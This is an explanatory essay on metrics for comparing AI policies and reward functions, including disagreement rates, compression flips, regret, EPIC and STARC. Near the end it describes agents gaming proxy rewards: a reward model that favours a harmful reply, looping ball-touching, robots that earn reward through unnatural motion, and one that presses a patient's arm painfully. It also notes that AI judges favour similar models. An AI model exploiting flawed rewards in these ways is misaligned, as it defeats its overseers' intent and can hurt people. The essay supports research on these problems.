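| 0.25 | Q | 0.75 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | P | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | Q | 0.999 | 99.9 | 0.999 |

The bound is exact for P, whose only mistake is the most serious one. For Q it is a hundred times too high, because all of Q's mistakes are minor. When the probability of an emergency is below 1/101, P is the better policy, and ranking the two by disagreement gives the right order. The ranking is wrong when the probability is between 1/101 and 1/2.

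### How small disagreements compound

The bound assumes that an action doesn't affect which situation comes next, but a driver's actions do. Suppose a program learns to drive by imitating an expert's recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning. The expert stays on the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting out of a ditch. If one mistake puts the car in a ditch, the program may make mistakes from then on.

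*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that limits how much worse a copy can perform than the expert it imitates. If each step of a task has a loss between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations the expert encounters, then over *T* steps the copy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. For an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the maximum possible loss over 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

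One copy that reaches this limit always drives into the ditch on the first step, but would match the expert on the other 99 if it were still on the road. Its average error rate on the expert's situations is 1/100, and it loses all 100 steps. Another copy, with a one per cent chance of leaving the road at each step, loses about 37 steps on average. The two copies have the same rate of disagreement, so the rate alone can't predict the loss.

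Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, in which the copy drives while the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reaches. DAgger adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the copy and lets it drive again. Suppose the copy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, and that an expert who took over after any single mistake would end up at most *u* worse off. Over *T* steps, the copy then does at most *uT*ε worse than the expert. With *u* = 1, an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound is 1 instead of 100. DAgger did better than earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

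If even an expert could not get the car out of the ditch, *u* could be 100, and the limit would be 100 again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, methods that can consult the expert during training do no better than behaviour cloning.

Later work suggests that behaviour cloning is often better than the *T*² bound implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study copies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a copy more the lower the probability it gave the expert's action. They assume that the expert doesn't act at random, that the same policy applies at every step, and that the set of policies the program can learn includes the expert's. For a fixed number of demonstrations, doubling the length of the task doubles the guaranteed limit on lost reward, whereas under the older analysis it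 quadruples. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the possible reward that was lost didn't grow with the length of the task.

The analysis looks at whole runs instead of single steps, which also helps with the two bad drivers. If a copy has a probability δ of departing from the expert at some point in a run, it can lose at most δ*T*. The copy that always errs on the first step has a δ of 1 and a limit of 100, which equals its actual loss. The copy that risks an error at every step has a δ of 0.63 and a limit of 63, compared with its actual loss of 37. For tasks with many steps, the share of runs that contain a disagreement is therefore often more informative than the share of steps that do.

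Foster and colleagues assume that the program can represent the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, 2025) shows that without this assumption, any training method that resembles predicting the next word must let errors grow with the length of the sequence. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that when the copy could not fully represent the expert, the loss depended strongly on the length of the task with behaviour cloning, and less so with DAgger. It suggests that this mismatch may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations.

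Total variation is a poor measure of disagreement when actions are continuous. Two programs that steer at 10.00 and 10.01 degrees have a total variation of 1, although passengers wouldn't notice the difference, so engineers have to measure how far apart the actions are instead. Even then, small errors can grow exponentially, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent this.

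Training a copy on its own situations can also leave it different from the original in other situations. *CoRD* (2026) examines small language models that learn from a larger "teacher" model's assessments of text the small models wrote. Before this training, the small models were 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher when continuing the teacher's text than when continuing their own, and most of that gap remained afterwards. Any report of the distance between two models should therefore include whose text they were continuing.

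### Answers that flip after compression

Engineers often shrink a language model by storing its weights in fewer bits, then check whether its accuracy has dropped. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models shrunk in six ways with the 16-bit originals on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

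Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, 30 of its right answers become wrong, 30 of its wrong answers become right, and 15 wrong answers change to different wrong answers. Accuracy is still 60 per cent because the first two changes cancel out, but 7.5 per cent of the answers have changed. The flip rate, which counts changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, is 6 per cent. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise their flip rates on multiple-choice questions by 20 to 40 per cent.

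Compression corrects as many answers as it spoils, which Dutta and colleagues explain by the gap between the probabilities of a model's two most probable answers. Compression changes these probabilities slightly, which is more likely to change the answer when the gap is small. On one set of questions, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had an average gap of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0 per cent of that model's right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones.

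Small models can change much more. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) simulated storing a 0.6-billion-parameter model at different precisions and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions.

| Bits per weight | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy's |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.5% | – |
| 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 50.6% |

The 6-bit copy is slightly more accurate than the 8-bit copy, but gives a different answer to nearly one question in six. Some of this difference is background noise, since even the 8-bit copy differs from the 16-bit original on 5.0 per cent of questions.

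Whether flips matter depends on what the compressed model is for. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the real task closely resembles the test. But someone who replaces a model with a smaller copy usually wants the same behaviour. Using both GPT-4 and their own reading to judge conversations, Dutta and colleagues found that copies with many flips were significantly worse.

Disagreement between two copies doesn't show which of them is wrong. Khan and T tested whether it could at least warn users of likely errors. Their best disagreement score ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 68.4 per cent of the time. A score based only on how evenly the 8-bit copy spread its probability over the options did so 68.2 per cent of the time, without a second copy. Asking the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order worked better, at 73.2 per cent.

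### Shifts that don't change the answer

Counting flipped answers misses changes that don't alter an answer. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers questions about pictures. Storing the model at 4 bits flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers, but could still shift the scores for "yes" and "no" towards those the model gives when shown an averaged image instead of the real one.

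Total variation and the KL divergence both register such shifts. To find out how they relate to flips, Almeida Felicio compared 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies, giving the original and the copy the same preceding text at every point. The share of points where the most probable next word changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. This empirical regularity doesn't always hold. The policies with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for the left button have a total variation of 0.3 but the same most probable action, while policies with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 have a total variation of only 0.02 but different most probable actions. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports a similar median ratio, 0.92, for rounding the weights of a model that chooses from a fixed list of options, but total variation predicted flips poorly when parts of the model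 were deleted.

For small disturbances, flips in the leading word rise roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so four times the divergence means about twice as many flips. This is because the gap between the two leading words changes in proportion to the size of the disturbance, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size.

Averaging adds a further complication, because texts with the same average KL divergence can have different flip rates. If one text has a divergence of 0.01 at each of 100 words, and another has a divergence of 1 at one word and 0 at the other 99, both average 0.01. But the average square root is 0.1 for the first text and 0.01 for the second, which suggests ten times as many flips in the first. Almeida Felicio found that the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and collections of text. When two compression methods came from reports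 on different models and texts, and their flip rates differed by at least a tenth, the method with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11 per cent of cases and the lower total variation in 1 per cent.

These comparisons reset the copy to the original's text after every word, so they don't measure how differences compound. If each word had an independent 5 per cent chance of differing, about 64 per cent of 20-word answers would differ from the original somewhere, and the copy would then be continuing a different text. Many of those differences could be harmless changes of wording, which a word-by-word comparison can't distinguish from changes of meaning.

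### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right on a random 90 per cent of questions, they will both be right on 81 per cent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

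Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the real ones and their mistakes fell evenly on the wrong options. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate on four-option questions have a chance agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or about 0.813. If they actually agree on 90 per cent of answers, κ is 0.46. Two models that are each 50 per cent accurate have a chance agreement of 0.333, so the same 90 per cent agreement gives a κ of 0.85. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the models' probabilities instead of just their top answers.

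Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 language models and found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion by counting how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two models from different developers, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

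Shared mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 per cent, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, and the researchers note that proving similarity causes the bias would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

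Adjusting for chance agreement requires knowing the right answers. κ also doesn't measure how close a policy is to the best one. A perfect policy makes no mistakes, so its observed agreement with any other policy equals that policy's accuracy, and so does the agreement expected by chance. In the four-situation example, κ between the best policy and either P or Q is therefore 0.

### Distances between rankings

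One can also compare people's stated values by having each person rank the same list and counting the disagreements between rankings. The normalised Kendall tau distance is the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for exactly reversed ones. Suppose Anna ranks safety first, then honesty, privacy and politeness. Ben swaps the top two and Clara swaps the bottom two. Four values make six pairs, and each swap reverses one of them, so Ben and Clara are both at a distance of 1/6 from Anna, even though Ben disagrees with her about what matters most. Some variants give more weight to differences near the top, but someone has to choose the weights.

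In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used this distance to compare people with AI models. They took pairs of answers from two sets of training data and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles. When two principles favoured different answers, the researchers recorded which principle the person or model sided with. They used these results to score and rank the principles, much as chess ratings rank players. The rankings of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from people's.

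The ranking of values inferred from someone's choices may differ from the ranking they state. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test that ranks 16 values in both ways for the same language model. For the stated ranking, researchers ask the model which of two values is more important, without any context. For the revealed ranking, they give the model about 3,000 dilemmas and rate each value by how often the model chooses the action that supports it.

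A large distance between rankings may make little difference to behaviour. In Buyl and colleagues' data, principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 per cent of answer pairs, so their order didn't matter in the rest. A distance of zero doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, since two agents with the same ranking can still choose differently between gambles.

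## Regret and distances between reward functions

An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by following one policy instead of a better comparison policy. Unlike policy disagreement, regret accounts for how much utility each mistake loses. In the four-situation example, the best policy has an expected utility of 25.75, so policy P has a regret of 25 and policy Q has a regret of 0.75. P's single mistake loses about 33 times as much expected utility as Q's three mistakes combined.

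### Choosing the comparison

Regret is a harsh measure when it compares a program with a best policy that nobody could have followed. Suppose a program guesses 100 coin tosses, 83 of which turn out to be heads, and gets 80 right. Its regret is 20 compared with perfect foresight, but only 3 compared with always guessing heads, the best fixed guess in hindsight. Researchers who study programs that make repeated choices often use the second comparison. They call a program "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls to zero or below as the rounds go on. The term has this meaning in the title of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's paper on DAgger.

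Regret against the best fixed action can be negative. Suppose each of the four situations comes up once, and the correct button is red in the first two and green in the last two. The best fixed action is always pressing green, which earns 101 points. P earns 3 points, so its regret is 98, and Q earns 100, so its regret is 1. The best policy earns 103 points, so its regret is −2. It can beat the best fixed action because it can change buttons between situations.

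Worst-case regret is the largest regret a policy could have over some range of possibilities. If the emergency has probability *p* and the routine situations share the rest, P's regret is 100*p* and Q's is 1 − *p*. When *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst cases are 100 for P and 1 for Q. If engineers are sure that *p* is at most 0.005, P's worst case falls to 0.5 while Q's is still 1. Which policy has the lower worst-case regret therefore depends on which values of *p* the engineers rule out.

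### Dividing by the range

Regret is a difference between utilities, so adding 100 points to every outcome doesn't change it. The unit is still arbitrary, as it is for utility. Multiplying every utility by ten raises the regrets to 250 and 7.5 without changing any preference.

One remedy is to divide regret by the gap between the expected utilities of the best and worst policies. In the example, this gap is 25.75 points, so P's normalised regret is 0.97 and Q's is 0.03, and rescaling the points changes neither figure. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) defend this division by arguing that a loss matters in proportion to the amount at stake, so losing one point is serious if only slightly more than one point could be lost.

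The range, however, depends on which options the engineer counts. Suppose the emergency also offers a third action worth −10,000 points, which neither P nor Q ever takes. The worst policy now has an expected utility of −2,500, and the normalised regrets fall to about 0.01 for P and 0.0003 for Q. An engineer who accepted normalised regrets below 0.05 would have rejected P before listing the third action and would accept it afterwards. The ratio between the two regrets stays the same, so the engineer can still use them to compare policies within one problem.

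Leaving out a good option also distorts the result. If nobody has thought of the action that resolves the emergency, the best known policy earns 0.75 points and P appears to have no regret.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) narrow the range for language models by counting only policies within a fixed KL divergence of the model before training. This excludes policies that training would be unlikely to reach, but someone has to choose the limit. They also found this version hard to compute because it requires knowing the best policy within the limit.

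### When the true utilities are missing

All these figures require the true utility function. The four-situation example stipulates one, but for human values nobody has it.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. It represents what the agent wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and looks for one that explains the agent's actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. As with the finished weights of an actor–critic program, correct behaviour alone doesn't reveal how much each situation matters.

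Mistakes can reveal more if the observer knows how they relate to the stakes. Observers commonly assume that the odds of choosing the better action grow exponentially with its advantage. Suppose a nurse takes the right action 90 per cent of the time for routine requests and 99 per cent of the time in emergencies. The odds are 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, and the ratio of their logarithms is about 2.1, so the observer would conclude that an emergency matters about twice as much as a routine request. If it actually matters 100 times as much, and the nurse can't avoid every slip, that inference is badly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude from a general mathematical analysis that very mild errors in such assumptions can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

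Engineers usually test a learned reward function by training an agent on it and seeing how the agent behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead, since a good reward function fails the test if training goes badly and a bad one can pass by luck. For example, suppose a user prefers A to B to C, but the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. An agent that can reach all three will correctly choose A, but if A later becomes unavailable, it will choose C even though the user prefers B.

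Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions directly, without training an agent. Measuring a learned function's error this way still requires the true reward function, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. A stand-in can help, but somebody must first establish how close it is to the true function. If it is within 0.05, and the learned function is within 0.1 of the stand-in, then the learned function is within 0.15 of the true one.

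### Differences that cannot affect choice

Subtracting one reward function from another, step by step, is a poor way to measure the distance between them. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates huge differences but leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Two functions can also have nearly equal rewards but opposite preferences, for example if one adds a thousandth of a point for the right action and the other deducts a thousandth.

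Another harmless change is potential shaping. Engineers often add rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster, but this can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The remedy is to give each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*) and add

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

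to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

Suppose γ is 0.9, having the ball has a potential of 5 and not having it has a potential of 0. Gaining the ball adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 points, and losing it subtracts 5. A player who gains the ball and loses it on the next step gets 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so repeating the cycle gains nothing. Over a long game, the additions sum to minus the potential of the starting state. This sum is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which is best.

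### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC, first removes any potential shaping. It replaces the reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in *s*′, with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*M*(*s*′) − *M*(*s*) − γ*M*,

where *M*(*s*) is the average reward for a step that starts in *s*, with the action and the next state drawn at random from chosen distributions, and *M* is the average of *M*(*s*) over all states.

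In the football example, with all samples equally likely, the shaping rewards average −2.75 for steps that start with the ball, 2.25 for steps that start without it, and −0.25 overall. The corrected reward for gaining the ball is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−2.75) − 2.25 − 0.9 × (−0.25) = 0. The corrected reward is also zero for the other three possible steps, so the correction has removed the shaping.

The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two corrected reward functions over a sample of steps, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. The correlation ignores the units of both functions. The distance is

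√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent functions, 1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

EPIC can distinguish reward functions that have the same best policy in one environment but not in another. In a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared a reward function that favours a path along the middle row with one that has a cliff beside that row. The best policy for both follows the middle row if every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for the second function detours along the top row to avoid falling. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

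A larger experiment used a maze in which an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions in four ways, calculated their distances from the true one, and trained agents on each. They took the sample of steps from an agent moving at random, from an expert, or from a mixture of both.

| Reward function | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | True score after training |
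|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from behaviour, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from behaviour, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the four learned functions, smaller distances went with better scores, and the order was the same in all three samples. Results were similar in a second maze with the wall moved. In that maze, agents trained on the reward learned from preferences scored better than agents trained on the true reward, −5.0 against −6.6. Scores after training therefore partly reflect how well the training went, which is a good reason to measure the reward function separately.

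Gleave and colleagues designed the last function in the table to have a misleadingly small distance from the true reward. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random agents rarely reach that spot and experts almost never do, so the function looks nearly perfect with either sample. An agent trained on it does about as badly as one trained on the worst of the learned functions. The mixed sample exposes the problem because expert actions take the agent around the wall and random actions then lead it off the expert's route. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this need for broad coverage as EPIC's main practical limitation.

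### From EPIC distance to regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits regret. If an agent follows the best policy for a learned reward function instead of the best policy for the true one, the reward it loses is at most

16 × *K* × (size of the true rewards) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where the size is a root mean square and *K* describes how well the sample covers what the two best policies do. If one of them takes some step ten times as often as it occurs in the sample, *K* is at least 10. *K* is never below 1.

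The limit is loose. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every true reward is either 1 or −1. The total is then between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. Even with *K* at its minimum, the limit reaches 200 at a distance of 0.125, so it provides no guarantee at larger distances. The theorem proves that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but the evidence that moderate distances are informative comes from experiments.

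EPIC also gives no lower bound on regret, and Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance between reward functions could give one in every environment. If an agent's actions affect neither the next state nor its reward, every policy does equally well, so regret is always zero, however different the reward functions are.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues obtain limits in both directions by fixing the environment. Their distances, called STARC metrics, involve three steps.

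The first step removes potential shaping along with another difference that can't affect choice. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 10 points in one and 0 in the other is as good, on average, as paying 5 in both. One way to remove both differences is to replace each reward with the average, over the next states *S*′ that the environment can produce, of

*R*(*s*, *a*, *S*′) − *V*(*s*) + γ*V*(*S*′),

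where *V*(*s*) is the total reward that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, can expect from state *s*. The second step divides the result by its overall size, so that the unit no longer matters. The third measures how far apart the two results are.

EPIC distance can be misleading when reward functions share a large reward that the agent can't influence. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button each day, and then a fair coin decides whether the next day is sunny or rainy. Two reward functions both pay 1,000 points for sun and −1,000 for rain. One also pays a point for pressing red, and the other pays a point for pressing green. Their correlation is almost perfect because the weather dominates both, and with all steps weighted equally, their EPIC distance is 0.0005. But the agent can't control the weather, so the best policy for one function is the worst for the other, with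 a normalised regret of 1. STARC averages out the weather and puts the two functions at the maximum distance.

The opposite error is also possible. If both functions reward red, but one also rewards sun and the other rain, the agent should always press red under either function. STARC gives a distance of 0 and EPIC a distance of almost 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove general versions of both failures. No constant multiple of the EPIC distance limits normalised regret, whatever the environment, and EPIC can give a positive distance to two functions that rank all policies identically. This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues' theorem, because their limit on regret grows with the size of the rewards. With rewards of 1,000, that limit is well above a loss of one point a day.

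The distance EPIC gives for the first pair of functions is also reasonable for someone who doesn't know where the agent will work. In an environment where the buttons controlled the weather, an agent would act almost the same way under either function. EPIC is the better choice when the environment is unknown, and STARC is better when engineers can at least sample from it.

For STARC, the worst case covers every swap of one policy for another that the second reward function rates as no worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any given environment with finitely many states and actions, there are positive constants *L* and *U* such that

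*L* × distance ≤ worst-case normalised regret ≤ *U* × distance.

They also prove that any two distances with this property agree up to constant factors, and call this "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure distance between reward functions. That is a little strong, because distances that agree up to constant factors can still rank reward functions differently. One valid STARC metric might put two learned functions at 0.2 and 0.3 from the true reward function, while another puts them at 0.4 and 0.3. The bounds on regret can also be wide. If *L* were 0.1 and *U* were 10, a distance of 0.05 would be compatible with any normalised regret from 0.005 to 0.5.

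Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret. DARD, a distance from 2022 that takes some account of the environment, reached 0.782, and a STARC metric with the same last two steps as EPIC reached 0.856. Changing how the STARC metric measured size and distance raised this to 0.873. The STARC metrics did clearly better than EPIC, though randomly generated environments may not resemble real tasks.

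STARC is harder to estimate in a continuous environment. Skalse and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm, using a version in which opposite reward functions are 2 apart. A function that differed from the true one only by potential shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a function with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the negative of the true one. Sampling noise had inflated the distances, probably because the method adds up absolute differences, so the estimates were useful only for ranking the functions, which they did correctly.

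### A proxy with the right best policy

Confusing two reward functions can be dangerous even when they share a best policy. Suppose engineers use a proxy for the four-situation example that gives 1 point for the right action in every situation, including the emergency. The proxy has the same best policy as the original reward function, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would have no regret.

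| Policy | Proxy score | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 25.75 |
| P | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.25 | 25 |

But training may stop short of the best policy. Moving from Q to P triples the proxy score but loses 24.25 of the 25.75 points at stake, or 94 per cent. The worst case is replacing Q with a policy that gets only one routine request right, which leaves the proxy score at 0.25 and loses 24.75 points.

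An agent with limited abilities faces the same danger even if its training is perfect. If it can learn the right action in only three of the four situations, the proxy gives it no reason to make the emergency one of the three.

The version of STARC that Skalse and Abate use runs from 0 to 1. In each situation here, only the gap between the rewards for the two actions matters. The gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 100 for the true reward and 1, 1, 1 and 1 for the proxy. After each list is scaled to the same length, the cosine of the angle between them is 103/(100.015 × 2), or 0.515, and the distance is √((1 − 0.515)/2), or about 0.49. That is closer to the distance for unrelated rewards (0.71) than for equivalent ones (0), even though the proxy has exactly the right best policy.

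### Low error, high regret

Developers of language models usually can't calculate such a distance. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains, they have no direct access to the true reward, so they train a reward model to stand in for it. They normally test the reward model by its accuracy, or how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. In the four-situation example, the proxy always scores the right action above the wrong one, so its accuracy is 100 per cent despite the loss in moving from Q to P.

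A reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead an agent trained to maximise its scores. Suppose a model scores 1,000 possible replies to a question, with true values ranging from 0 to 1. It scores 999 of them exactly right but gives the last one, a harmful reply worth 0, a score of 2. Its average error is only 0.002, but an agent that maximises the score will always give the harmful reply, so its normalised regret will be 1.

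The average error is even smaller, two millionths, if the test data come from a cautious system that gives the harmful reply once in a million answers. Engineers could rule out the failure by requiring an average error below one millionth, because the model must overrate the harmful reply by at least a point to rank it highest. But to set that threshold, they would have to know how rare the worst replies are in their data. Lukas Fluri and colleagues make the general point in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), which says that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

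Wen and colleagues measured how much this matters for language models. They trained ten reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter model, reversing a different share of the human preferences in each one's training data. They then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in true reward from training on the proxy with the gain from training on the true reward itself. For example, if training on the true reward raises the model's score from 10 to 20, and training on the proxy raises it from 10 to 16, the proxy achieves 60 per cent of the gain.

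More accurate proxies generally delivered more of the gain. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the language model wrote several answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, and 0.61 when reinforcement learning changed the language model itself. Proxies with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. For reinforcement learning, the most informative accuracy tests compared top-ranked answers with middling ones, probably because training pushes the model towards answers near the top. Testing five answers per question instead of two helped a little.

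The "true" reward in these experiments was itself a reward model, trained the same way as the proxies. Human preferences may differ from a reward model in less regular ways, so accuracy could be a worse guide in practice than these correlations suggest.

### Recent uses of reward distances

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances like EPIC and STARC when a dataset includes the true rewards. Recent studies have used these distances mostly in simulated environments. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models that judge an agent's progress from images, and finds that extra training substantially reduced their EPIC distance from the true reward in every environment tested.

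*Learning from Failures* (2025) uses a measure it calls STARC to evaluate reward models inferred from trained language models, but the formula is not one of Skalse and colleagues' metrics. The formula stretches and shifts the true scores to fit the inferred ones as closely as possible, then takes the average squared error. Dividing all the inferred scores by ten therefore divides the error by 100, although the ranking of answers stays the same. The measure also allows only one shift for the whole dataset, so a reward model that equally raised its scores for all answers to easy questions would look less faithful, even though this can't affect which answer it favours.

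The least encouraging result comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies language models that write reward functions for simulated robots and revise them after each round of training based on the robot's performance. On one set of tasks, the best functions were 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward by EPIC distance, compared with 0.65 for random functions. But further rounds didn't bring them closer, and the distance barely predicted how well the robots performed, with rank correlations of −0.08 and 0.08 on two sets of tasks.

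This doesn't refute the earlier maze experiment. The sampled steps came from competent robots, and narrow samples like this hid the mirage. All the functions were also fairly close to the benchmark's reward, which makes a correlation harder to find. Most importantly, EPIC deliberately ignores potential shaping because it doesn't change which policy is best. But shaping can greatly change how quickly a robot learns, which may decide which robot scores higher when training is limited.

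The benchmark's own reward was not always a good standard either. On tasks that asked a humanoid robot to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned over 75 per cent of the available reward, but the two human raters, who both co-wrote the study, judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote policies by hand that earned comparable rewards by hopping while facing backwards or rocking on the spot. In another task, a simulated robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A learned reward function at distance zero from that benchmark's reward would have given the robot an equally high score.
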